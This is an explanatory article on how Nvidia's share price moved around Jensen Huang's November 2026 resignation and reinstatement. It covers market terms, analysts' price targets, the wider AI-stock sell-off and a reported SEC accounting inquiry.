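# Nvidia's share price during Jensen Huang's exit and return in November 2026, and the debate over an AI bubble

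## Nvidia, Jensen Huang's exit and the market terms

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors on which most large artificial-intelligence systems run. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, had led it for 33 years when he resigned as chief executive in November 2026, during a scandal over his private life and an alleged foreign intelligence operation. The board brought him back less than two weeks later. Nvidia's shares fell by about a quarter while he was out and rose 31% on the day he returned. Because the company is so large and finances so many of its own customers, the swings added to an existing debate over whether investment in AI has become a bubble, with prices well above what plausible future earnings can justify.

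### What Nvidia sells, and why AI companies need it

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which it first sold to video game players. Drawing a moving picture requires doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once, so a GPU has thousands of small cores that work in parallel, while an ordinary computer's central processor has a few fast ones. GPUs also suit neural networks, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, because training and running them mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, and a GPU can divide that work among its cores.

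A leading AI model needs many thousands of GPUs working together, so Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that connects them and complete systems for data centres. Programmers control the chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and have been writing code for it for almost two decades. A company that wants to switch has to find chips that are as fast and then rewrite or retest much of that code. Some companies have done this, at least in part. AMD sells competing GPUs, Broadcom helps large customers design their own chips, and Google trains its models on processors it designed itself. Most of the industry still depends heavily on Nvidia.

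*Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, $89 billion of it from its data-centre business. Its operating income was $63.7 billion, about two-thirds of revenue. Three quarters earlier, Nvidia had reported revenue of $57.0 billion, and Huang had said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". A chief executive has good reason to say that, but growth of 69% in quarterly revenue over nine months, at such margins, is hard to explain unless buyers have few alternatives they like as well.

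Nvidia also finances the AI industry by investing in companies that use its chips and helping others to borrow. Dayen (2026) argues in *The Bank of Nvidia* that this financial power is the real issue in the affair. In his view, a single supplier has gained control over the AI industry in ways that threaten the industry's finances and, through them, the world economy. Franzen is more cautious about what Huang's departure alone could do. He points out that chips already in data centres keep working when a chief executive leaves, and that a business using AI productively has no immediate reason to stop. He thinks the risk is to expansion that nobody has yet built or paid for.

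### How one company can move the whole market

A company's *market capitalisation* is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so at its closing price of $162.85 on 13 November, the company was worth about $3.9 trillion. Each $1 change in the share price moves that total by about $24 billion.

A company's size matters because the best-known share indexes give big companies more weight. The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies, weights each one roughly in proportion to its market capitalisation. The Nasdaq 100, made up of large non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, uses a modified version of the same rule. A company's direct effect on an index is its weight multiplied by the percentage change in its share price. For example, if a company with a hypothetical weight of 8% sees its shares fall by 10% and nothing else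 moves, the index falls by 0.8%. Anyone whose pension is in a fund that tracks the index shares that loss.

Nvidia also moves the market less mechanically, because investors treat news about it as news about its suppliers, its customers and everyone else who has bet on AI. Both effects were visible on the morning of Huang's return. Before the market opened on 23 November, Nvidia was up 31% and the Nasdaq 100 was up 7.2%, according to *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, stock jumps 30% premarket* (2026). Nvidia alone could have lifted the index that much only if it made up about 23% of it. If its weight was smaller, other companies' shares must have risen too.

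Other forces can outweigh either effect. In the week to 13 November, when Huang resigned, Nvidia lost 12.75% while the S&P 500 gained 2.5% and the broader Nasdaq Composite 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). At the illustrative weight of 8%, Nvidia would have pulled an index down by about one percentage point that week, but the other companies more than made up for it.

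### The exit and the return

The main events took less than four weeks.

- 29 October: *The New York Times* published the report to which Franzen links for the espionage allegation.
- 8 November: Huang apologised to Nvidia's staff for an extramarital affair. On the same day NVIDIA announced that independent directors would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board added that it had confidence in him.
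- 10 November: NVIDIA named the investigator, Joon H. Kim, a former acting US Attorney in New York. The company had no board chair and no chief compliance officer at the time, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*, pointed out.
- 11 November: *The New York Times* published a further report about Huang's conduct. The board accepted his resignation as president, chief executive and director.
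- 12 November: NVIDIA announced the resignation without giving a reason. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance post while the board looked for a successor. Harvey C. Jones, a director since 1993, became the company's first chair.
- 17 November: Nvidia reported its quarterly results. Jones told investors that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, words that Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, set against what followed.
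- 23 November: NVIDIA announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang in all three roles, with immediate effect. Kress went back to being chief financial officer only.

In NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company*, his email of 8 November, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and said he would cooperate with the inquiry into the national security concerns. The rest of what the press reported is allegation. *The New York Times*, as Franzen summarises it, reported that US intelligence believes one woman, an executive at a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips, is a Chinese spy who targeted Huang, and that he also had a relationship with a subordinate. Nvidia and the cloud company, Megaspeed, have denied wrongdoing, according to Almazora (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears*. Dayen writes that the woman "probably wasn't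 a Chinese spy", though he thinks there is significant evidence for a separate charge, that Chinese AI companies gained access to Nvidia's most advanced chips through Megaspeed. Nvidia's board said at the outset that it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. When it reinstated Huang, it added that, after hearing from senior US officials, it was confident his return posed no security risk. These statements leave open whether a foreign service targeted him, which the directors were to continue investigating.

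News reports put Huang's absence at either 11 or 12 days. Both figures are defensible, because the count to 23 November can start on either the 12th or the 11th. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2026), the report that an American listed company must file after a major event, records that the board accepted his resignation on 11 November, effective immediately. Kress signed that filing on the 12th, the day of the public announcement, and Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) is among the accounts that date the departure to the 12th. There is a smaller disagreement about the reinstatement date. Inside the Suits' *Cooperating with the committee investigating him* (2026), a page on a minor site that tracks executives' statements, gives Sunday 22 November, whereas EconoTimes' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive* (2026) cites a company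 filing for the 23rd. Both could be right if the directors voted on the Sunday and the decision took effect on the Monday.

The announcements matter more to the share price than the board's paperwork, because investors can respond only to what they know or suspect. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on Thursday 12 November and his return on Monday 23 November, both before trading began. Investors therefore knew he was gone for seven full trading days. Doubt about him began earlier, because the reports and the inquiry came before the resignation.

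### Terms for reading the price moves

The *closing price* is the price at the end of a trading day, and an *intraday price* is any price during it. The difference hardly matters on most days, but it mattered a good deal on 12 November, when Nvidia fell by more than 13% at the opening and cut the loss to about 5% within roughly an hour, according to ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Outlets also differed on the size of the opening drop. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) quoted the Associated Press for a fall of 14% and NBC News for one of 12%, and put the loss at about 4% around midday. These figures may all be correct, because the price was changing every few minutes. The same day can be reported as a crash if a headline uses the lowest price, or as a dip if it uses the close.

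A percentage rise does not cancel out a fall of the same percentage, because the rise starts from a lower base. If a share drops by 25% from $100 to $75, a 31% rise takes it to about $98, still slightly below where it began.

A *correction* is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from its recent high, and a *bear market* is a fall of at least 20%. Nvidia's shares lost 12.75% in the week of the resignation, but this was not a market correction, because a correction describes an index and the main indexes rose that week.

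A *bubble* is a state in which prices or investment are well above what plausible future earnings can justify, and people keep buying because they expect further rises. The usual example is the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq Composite lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, even though the internet later became about as important as the optimists had said. Because the definition depends on future earnings, people who agree on current prices can still disagree about whether there is a bubble.

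*Circular financing* is an arrangement in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees the debts of a customer that buys the supplier's products. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is an example, because OpenAI runs its models on Nvidia's chips. The arrangement often involves a third company. As Franzen describes it, the supplier invests in an AI company, the AI company rents computing capacity from a data-centre operator, and the operator buys the supplier's hardware.

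Such deals are defensible because they let a promising customer get equipment before it earns enough to pay for it. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses both a buyer and the value of its investment, and it may have to honour a guarantee as well. Franzen cites an International Monetary Fund review of 14 AI deals since 2023, which found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt linked to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. He warns that these sums overlap and should not be read as one pool of independent spending. He also cites a Reuters investigation of 1 October, before Huang left, which reported that some lenders wanted stronger guarantees because they doubted how long Nvidia's chips would earn enough to support the borrowing. Rapid progress, which helps to sell the newest chips, also reduces the value of older ones as security for a loan.

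*Key-person risk* is the part of a company's value that depends on one individual staying in the job. If investors would pay $100 for a share with a certain chief executive in charge and $85 without, $15 of the price depends on that person. Huang was an unusually clear case. He had dozens of direct reports, which Almazora, citing Reuters, took as a sign of his tight control over the company. He had no obvious successor, and Stanciuc recalled that he had said of himself in January, "There will never be one like me."

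It was much less clear how much of Nvidia's value depended on Huang, and the analysts Almazora quoted on the day of the resignation approached the question differently. Ryuta Makino of the fund manager Gabelli expected no early damage because Nvidia had already secured many of its deals and much of its supply. He was worried about 2029 and 2030, after the generations of chips that Nvidia has already planned. Steve Kolano of the advisory firm Integrated Partners wanted to know whether Huang still drove the technology or had become mainly the company's public face. According to a Reuters report that Franzen cites, investors were partly afraid that a successor would be less willing than Huang to finance the industry's expansion. On that view, some of the key-person risk lay outside Nvidia, with the customers who were counting on its support.

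## The fall around the resignation, 9 to 16 November

Nvidia's shares had been falling for five weeks when Huang resigned. They set their record close of $239.24 on 6 October. That morning they had touched $243.37, which valued the company at $5.86 trillion, according to *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Nvidia had forecast sales growth of 70% for its 2028 financial year, compared with the 45% investors expected, and had added $150 billion to its share buyback plan. Even then the price was only about 17 times the next year's expected profit, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) described as near a multi-year low.

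| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | Below the record close | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $239.24 | – | – | Record close |
| 6 November | $186.64 | – | 22.0% | Last close before Huang's apology |
| 9 November | about $178.70 | −4.3% | 25.3% | First session after the apology |
| 10 November | $168.89 | −5.5% | 29.4% | High inflation figures |
| 11 November | about $173.70 | +2.9% | 27.4% | Last close before the announcement |
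| 12 November | $166.19 | −4.34% | 30.5% | Resignation announced |
| 13 November | $162.85 | −2.01% | 31.9% | – |
| 16 November | about $156.10 | −4.12% | 34.7% | AI shares fall broadly |

The record close and the 10 November close come from Phillips's *Nvidia Shares Just Crashed Nearly 30% in Five Weeks* (2026), and the 6 November close comes from Rahman's *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (2026). Each price marked "about" was calculated from a neighbouring close and the percentage change in news reports.

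### How much of the fall came first

Nvidia's share price fell by about $83 between 6 October and 16 November. About $53 of that fall, or 63%, came by 6 November, before Huang admitted the affair or the board announced its inquiry. The price fell another $13 over the next three sessions, while Huang was still in the job as far as investors knew. The remaining $18, about a fifth of the total, came after Nvidia announced that he had left.

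Euronews' *What could Nvidia be worth without Jensen Huang?* (2026) correctly reported on 13 November that Nvidia had lost about $1.8 trillion in market value since its record, but the loss on the day of the announcement was about $180 billion.

The $53 is harder to divide, because the first espionage report appeared on 29 October, in the middle of the decline. Cameron (2026), in *What Nvidia's share price could look like without Jensen Huang*, wrote that Nvidia had lost more than $1 trillion between that report and the morning of 12 November, when it was worth around $4 trillion. That would put the shares at roughly $207 or higher just before the report, so no more than about $32 of the fall came before it. There was other bad news after 29 October, too. Cameron also pointed to a sell-off across technology shares, which he put down to the midterm elections and fears of slower AI spending.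 Rahman reported that AI companies lost billions of dollars in value on 5 November because investors worried that the Democrats' large victory would slow the building of data centres. The companies recovered some of those losses the next day.

### Five sessions against the market

The evidence for a cause specific to Nvidia is much stronger from 9 November. Its shares lost 12.75% in the five sessions to 13 November while the S&P 500 rose, a gap of about 15 percentage points. News about interest rates, inflation or oil would normally move most large companies in the same direction, and bad news about AI in general would at least have hurt other chipmakers.

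Price movements on individual days fit this reading. At 10:30 a.m. on 9 November, Nvidia was down 3.8% and the S&P 500 was up 1.9%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Fall 3.8% as Board Inquiry Draws Market Attention* (2026). Phillips warned against blaming all of the next day's fall on the scandal, since the whole market dropped after the inflation report. But *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, gave losses of only 0.38% for the S&P 500 and 0.60% for the Nasdaq 100, against 5.5% for Nvidia.

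The fall could have had a cause specific to Nvidia other than the prospect of losing Huang. Phillips thought investors were also pricing in a risk that Washington would permanently block Nvidia's chip sales to China. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks wanted the annual defence legislation to include a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced chips. Nvidia's filing put China at 8% of its revenue, but a short seller, an investor who profits if the shares fall, claimed the true figure was above 20%. The export bill alone is not a very convincing explanation for the fall on 10 November, because it would presumably restrict AMD too, and FinancialContent's *Why Nvidia (NVDA) shares are trading lower today* (2026) showed AMD up 1.3%. The scandal could still have made investors more worried about Nvidia's sales to China than about AMD's.

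More than half of that week's 12.75% loss also came before the announcement, as the shares were already down 6.9% for the week at the close on 11 November. Some of the fall was therefore a response to the allegations, the inquiry and the growing chance that Huang would resign.

### The trading of 12 November

The shares recovered slightly on 11 November. According to Cameron, they collapsed in overnight trading after the close, on reports of a second affair and that the board was considering whether to remove Huang. At 9:14 the next morning, after the resignation became public but shortly before the market opened, they were down 11.9%, according to CNBC figures that Almazora quoted. When the market opened, they fell as much as 14%, to about $149.

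Nvidia shares closed at $166.19 on 12 November, down 4.34%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that they fell 2.01% to $162.85 on 13 November, which implies a previous close within a cent of $166.19. The Associated Press figure of 30.5% below the record, which appears in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang's Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026), implies the same price.

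Anyone who bought at the day's low had therefore made about 11% by the close. Early in the session, AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the company's loss for the week at about $800 billion. The recovery reduced that loss to about $490 billion by the end of the day.

In *华尔街密集调降目标价，英伟达能否扛过大考？*, 葛 (2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai attributed the recovery to urgent public relations by the company and to investors who bought because the price had dropped. This is plausible, although the article has no trading data to support it. Some fund managers were talking like buyers. Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management, for example, told Almazora that the bad news could turn out to be an opportunity for patient investors. Most of the recovery came within about an hour of the opening, when investors had had little time to learn how Nvidia would manage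 without Huang, so it looks more like buyers deciding that the first price was too low than a response to anything new about the business.

AMD rose 5.86% and Broadcom 5.54% as Nvidia fell, which Xinhua attributed to investors looking for companies that would benefit from Nvidia's troubles. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management told Xinhua that customers would switch to AMD's or Google's chips if Nvidia's stopped being the best, and that "the demand for the chips is not going down". The S&P 500 lost 0.35%. If Nvidia made up 8% of the index, the illustrative weight used earlier, its fall would account for the whole loss. The AI company Nebius, which rents out computing power, fell 16.84%, but it had just published quarterly results, so its fall is poor evidence of how investors reacted to Huang's resignation.

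### The wider fall of 16 November

Nvidia lost another 4.12% on Monday 16 November, but this time most of the industry fell with it. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) reported losses of more than 6% at Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm, 5.58% at AMD and 3.92% at Broadcom. The S&P 500 fell 1.92% and the Nasdaq Composite 2.5%. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days, rose as much as 25% during the day.

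CNBC also reported that day that the board was not considering bringing Huang back, after weekend reports that he had discussed a return with people close to him. This news may have contributed to Nvidia's fall, but it can hardly explain why Intel fell further. The Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes again* (2026) attributed the weakness in AI shares to months of worries, first that prices had risen too far, then that high interest rates would leave less borrowed money for expansion, and most recently that the election would bring tougher rules for data centres. Traders also thought it nearly certain that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates in December.

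AMD and Broadcom had risen on the day of the announcement, but Nvidia's trouble may since have begun to affect other AI companies. If Huang's departure meant less money for AI companies as a whole, AMD could gain customers from Nvidia and still lose sales. That would not by itself explain why investors took two more sessions to see the danger.

Nvidia's fall was partly specific to the company. Even after the wider fall, the S&P 500 closed on 16 November about half a percent above its 6 November level, while Nvidia was 16% lower.

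### What analysts said they were pricing in

Several banks and brokerages cut their price targets for Nvidia in the days around the resignation. A price target is an estimate of a share's future price, usually a year ahead. The final column below compares each target with the 12 November close.

| Firm | Old target | New target | New target against $166.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore ISI | $465 | $186 | +12% |
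| Bernstein | $400 | $200 | +20% |
| Stifel | $315 | $205 | +23% |
| RBC | $330 | $230 | +38% |
| Mizuho | $250 | unchanged | +50% |
| Raymond James | $515 | unchanged | +210% |

The targets are from 葛. Even the analysts who cut their targets the most still expected the shares to rise. Oppenheimer withdrew its target, and its analyst Rick Schafer warned that talented staff might leave and innovation could slow.

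The brokerage Bernstein (no connection with the economist Jared Bernstein, whose views on an AI bubble come later) thought demand for the chips was strong but halved its target because it did not know who could replace Huang, according to EconoTimes' *Bernstein halves Nvidia price target to $200 on succession doubts* (2026). Its analyst Stacy Rasgon also cited the new allegations, possible investigations and the risk of more bad headlines. The cut seems to have come before the resignation was public, since EconoTimes published its article at 5:18 a.m. New York time and still called Huang the chief executive. *Nvidia stock faces rare downgrades* (Revell, 2026) reported that another firm, Baird, had downgraded the shares by 11 November. These analysts were reacting to the scandal while Huang was still in charge, so their cuts can't be attributed simply to his departure.

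Evercore's calculation is the clearest. Mark Lipacis multiplied his forecast of 2028 earnings, $23.27 per share, by eight to get $186. The old target of $465 was about 20 times the same forecast. He reportedly expected investors to pay less for each dollar of profit while the investigations continued, and was not predicting weaker demand for chips. His precedent was Apple, whose shares went from 38 times earnings to eight between 2007 and 2012 even though the business was growing strongly. The comparison is a little odd, because Apple's profits grew so fast that its share price still rose several times over, whereas Lipacis applied a similar compression to Nvidia more or less at once.

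Others focused on the deals and relationships that Huang had built. Makino, the Gabelli analyst, told Almazora that the effects would spread through the AI supply chain, since much of it was "propped up by Jensen himself". Kolano wondered whether a new chief executive would change Nvidia's plans for AI spending. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial doubted that customers who had queued for chips would leave because of a new chief executive, but thought a successor could break "everything that hasn't been built yet". Analysts told 葛 that customers would probably stay with Nvidia but give AMD a larger share of their orders as insurance.

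Two days before the resignation, Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives wrote that Nvidia would be worth 25% to 30% less without Huang, and he gave about a 15% chance that the board would remove him. If the shares would lose a fraction *d* of their value without Huang, and investors put the probability of his departure at *p*, the price already includes part of the loss. News of his departure should then cut the price by *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*), which is 22% to 27% with Ives's numbers. The shares actually fell 4.34% from the last close before the announcement to the first close after it.

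Ives's discount would produce a 4.34% fall only if investors had been 86% to 89% sure on 11 November that Huang would leave, which is hard to believe because the shares rose that day. Using his 15% probability instead gives a discount of only about 5%. This calculation is crude, since the resignation may also have brought some relief that the board had acted, and some investors may have expected Huang to come back. Still, the first day's close gives little support to a discount as high as 25%. Ives sounded calmer afterwards. He told 葛 that Nvidia was two to three years ahead of its nearest competitor, that its plans for the next few generations of chips were largely settled, and that the shares were "too cheap".

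Past scandals gave little indication of what would happen next. EconoTimes repeated a count by the financial firm StoneX, first reported by CBS News, of 12 companies whose chief executives had left over personal conduct. In the following year, seven of the shares did worse than the S&P 500 and five did better. If each share had an even chance of beating the index, at least seven of the 12 would do worse about 39% of the time.

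## Record results and the sell-off of 17 to 20 November

Nvidia reported its quarterly results after the market closed on Tuesday 17 November. Its sales and forecasts were better than investors had expected, but by Friday evening its shares had lost almost another fifth of their value.

### The results and the decision on Huang

Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. Net income was $65.3 billion, about double that of a year earlier. Operating income grew by 22% from the previous quarter, but net income grew by only 9%. The gap comes from items outside the main business, such as tax and gains or losses on investments.

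Wall Street had expected revenue of about $109 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, against expectations of about $125 billion. Revenue would then grow 12% in three months, slower than the 20% Nvidia had just reported. The company also raised its sales growth forecast for fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028) from 70% to 75%. The last three quarters of fiscal 2027 alone should bring in about $342 billion, so the extra five percentage points would add at least $17 billion in sales.

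The quarter ended more than two weeks before Huang resigned, so the results could not show how Nvidia would do without him. The forecasts were more informative on that point because the company issued them after he left. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track" and that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of systems, had made an explosive start.

The same evening, the new chair told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return as CEO during earnings call* (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026) had appeared by 5:37 p.m. New York time. The board reversed the decision six days later.

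### Four days of trading

| Date | Nvidia's closing price | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | about $155.50 | −0.44% | −1.03% | −0.74% | Results after the close |
| 18 November | about $151.00 | −2.9% | −0.23% | +0.42% | Federal Reserve minutes |
| 19 November | about $146.00 | −3.3% | −2.02% | −2.25% | Anthropic's first day of trading |
| 20 November | $125.53 | −14.01% | −3.70% | −5.28% | Report of an accounting inquiry |

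The last price comes from *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The three earlier prices are calculated from that price and the daily percentage changes.

Nvidia had slipped only slightly on Tuesday, when software companies led the market down. Salesforce lost 9.45% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Nvidia's shares rose in after-hours trading after the results came out, but closed down 2.9% on Wednesday (Choe, 2026, *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days*). On Thursday they were up nearly 5% early on but again closed lower, by 3.3%.

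Friday's fall was much larger, and was Nvidia's steepest in one day since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a cheap and capable AI model. Nvidia lost about $490 billion in market value, nearly three times what it had lost on the day it announced Huang's resignation. This left it worth about $3 trillion, and Ma ranked it fourth in the world, behind Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet.

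At $125.53, the shares cost less than 12 times annual earnings at the latest quarter's rate. They cost 5.4 times the earnings Mark Lipacis of Evercore had forecast for 2028, although his much-reduced price target had assumed a multiple of eight. Many investors either did not believe profits would reach his forecast or wanted a much higher return for the risk of waiting.

Reports of the wider market's losses on Friday differ because the selling got worse during the afternoon. At 1:44 p.m. the S&P 500 was down 2.2% and the Nasdaq Composite 3.6%, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026). The agency's closing report, relayed by Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), put the S&P 500's loss at 3.7%. The S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, both entered a correction, closing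 more than 10% below their recent highs. The S&P 500 fell for the seventh day in a row, its longest losing streak since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and had its worst week since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100 was briefly in a bear market during the day.

Those seven losing days were the same seven on which investors knew that Huang was gone. Even so, the S&P 500 would probably have entered a correction on the last day without Nvidia's fall on Friday. The index had closed on Thursday 8.2% below its record, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), so another 2% fall was enough for a correction. If Nvidia made up 8% of the index, the illustrative weight used earlier, its fall took off about 1.1 percentage points, and the other companies took off the remaining 2.6.

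### The proposed causes and the timing

Commentators offered at least five explanations for the week's losses. None of them fits all of the days.

The board's decision on Huang can explain Wednesday's fall at most. Nvidia fell that day while the Nasdaq Composite, which includes it, rose, so the cause was probably specific to the company. But investors had learned of the decision on Tuesday evening, and Xinhua reported that the shares rallied early on Wednesday before losing their gains. CNBC had also reported on Monday that the board was not considering Huang's return, so the announcement should not have been much of a shock. Investors may instead have been selling after good results that they had already counted on. They may also have been reacting to a first report, on Tuesday, that US regulators were investigating Nvidia.

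The decision is an even weaker explanation for Friday's fall. The board had announced nothing new, and President Trump said that day, "I'd like to see Jensen make a big apology and go back." If that remark had any effect, it presumably made people think Huang's chances of returning were better.

Worry about higher interest rates best explains Thursday's fall. Higher rates hurt share prices because they make profits that are years away worth less today and make borrowing for data centres more expensive. On Wednesday the Federal Reserve had published the minutes of its October meeting, in which almost all officials thought another rise would probably be right in December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) blamed Thursday's losses on this worry, while the Associated Press blamed fears that the AI boom was over. The breadth of the fall favours Xinhua's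 explanation. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 and more than 90% of its companies fell, and the Dow, which has less technology in it, dropped almost as much as the Nasdaq Composite. UnitedHealth and Nike, which have little to do with AI chips, each lost more than 5%.

On Friday, by contrast, technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 7.11% and shares in makers of everyday consumer goods rose 0.68%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The yield on ten-year US government bonds, the annual return that buyers demand, fell from Thursday's close of 5.05% to as low as 4.91% as investors bought the bonds for safety. A new fear of higher interest rates would normally have pushed the yield up. Traders' expectations of a rate rise in December hardly changed, since they had thought one almost certain all week.

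The timing of Thursday's swings in chip shares closely matched that of Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range, in the largest initial public offering on record. Chip shares rose on the news, and an index of American-listed semiconductor companies was up more than 4.7% early in the day. Anthropic's shares then reached $115.10 and fell back, and the chip index followed them down to a loss of 2.41%, as 葛 reported. Matt Maley of the brokerage Miller Tabak suggested that investors had bought in anticipation of the offering and sold once it happened.

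This could explain why Nvidia lost its early gain. It explains the whole day less convincingly, because Anthropic still closed 17% above its offer price, and a disappointing afternoon for one AI company is not an obvious reason to sell Nike shares. On Friday Anthropic fell 8.5%, less than Nvidia did. Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at Baird, thought the first day's swings were unimportant and said Anthropic's value would depend on the next three years.

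Worry about the cost of AI infrastructure explains which shares fell on Friday better than it explains why they fell that day, since investors already had the same reasons to worry on Thursday. AMD, Micron and Broadcom each lost more than 10%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 12.02%. These companies depend on data-centre construction, and investors had begun to doubt whether the builders would earn enough to justify the expense. The midterm elections had added to the worry. Michael Antonelli, also of Baird, told the Associated Press that the market was pricing in the end of the idea that AI could "spend unlimited amounts of money". He did not think the broader rise in share prices since October 2022 was over.

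Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Federal Reserve, warned on Thursday that data-centre construction could overheat the economy. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said the AI build-out was adding to inflation. If they are right, heavy spending on AI helps raise the interest rates at which AI companies borrow.

Friday's new development was a Reuters report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, was examining Nvidia's accounting. The report can't have started the fall, because Japan's Nikkei and South Korea's Kospi indexes had each lost more than 5% before New York opened. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026) also repeats Reuters' wording that Nvidia "extended losses" after the report. Selling in New York became much heavier around the middle of the day. Shortly before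 noon, the Associated Press' *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026) described the market as wavering, but by 1:44 p.m. AMD was down 10.9% and Broadcom 11.5%. Reuters had published its report by 3:17 p.m., when Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*, put Nvidia's loss at 12%. It is uncertain whether the report came before or after the heaviest selling of chip shares.

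Even if the report on Nvidia's accounts came first, it doesn't easily explain why investors sold AMD, whose shares had risen on Nvidia's troubles on 12 November. Investors might have feared that sales figures across the industry were unreliable. Funds with large losses on Nvidia might also have had to sell other holdings. Bénédicte Lowe of BNP Paribas was worried about this kind of selling when she told Xinhua that "no market can weather a proper unwind of the tech trade". Nvidia lost 14% and the other chipmakers lost more than 10%, so roughly speaking, less than four percentage points of Nvidia's loss were specific to the company. That estimate would be too low if the report also hurt the others.

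Most likely, then, something specific to Nvidia pulled its shares down on Wednesday, higher interest rates weighed on almost everything on Thursday, and investors sold AI shares as a group on Friday, with the accounting report making Nvidia's fall worse.

### The accounting inquiry

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 17 November that the SEC was conducting a civil investigation of Nvidia, partly into whether its disclosures had misled investors. Three days later Reuters, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. *The New York Times* confirmed this with its own sources, one of whom said the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. Many SEC investigations close without action. Neither Reuters nor the *Times* could say which accounting issues were involved (Dina 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia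 accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). The SEC gave Reuters no comment, and Nvidia did not reply to either news organisation.

Both outlets pointed to a change in how Nvidia divides its revenue by country. Nvidia used to assign each sale to the customer's billing address. Last year it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. The *Financial Times* reported that revenue billed through Singapore had grown 70% to $104 billion when Nvidia stopped disclosing it. The *Times* wrote that the change followed its own October 2025 report on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the espionage allegation.

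Dayen goes further and writes that Nvidia covered up the sales. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but there is also an innocent explanation. An invoice may go to a regional office that never receives the chips, so a headquarters can be a better guide than a billing address to who the customer is. Neither method would reveal that a Singapore company had bought chips and passed them to someone in China.

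The implications for shareholders depend heavily on what sort of accounting problem the SEC has in mind, if there is one. If Nvidia's breakdown of sales by country was misleading, total revenue and profit would still be correct, but investors would have underestimated how much business a change in export rules could remove. If Nvidia recorded sales too early, or counted sales it should not have, the totals would be wrong. On 20 November investors could not tell which it was. The report was also awkward for Kress, as Ma observed, because the interim chief executive had run Nvidia's finances for years.

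Doubts about the accounts grew on 4 December, when Nvidia said that "material weaknesses" in its internal controls had forced it to delay its quarterly filing with the SEC, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026). Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. A material weakness means there is a reasonable possibility that those checks would miss a significant error, not that anyone has found one. The disclosure still makes the record results of 17 November somewhat less reliable than they looked at the time.

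### How many of Nvidia's chips reach China

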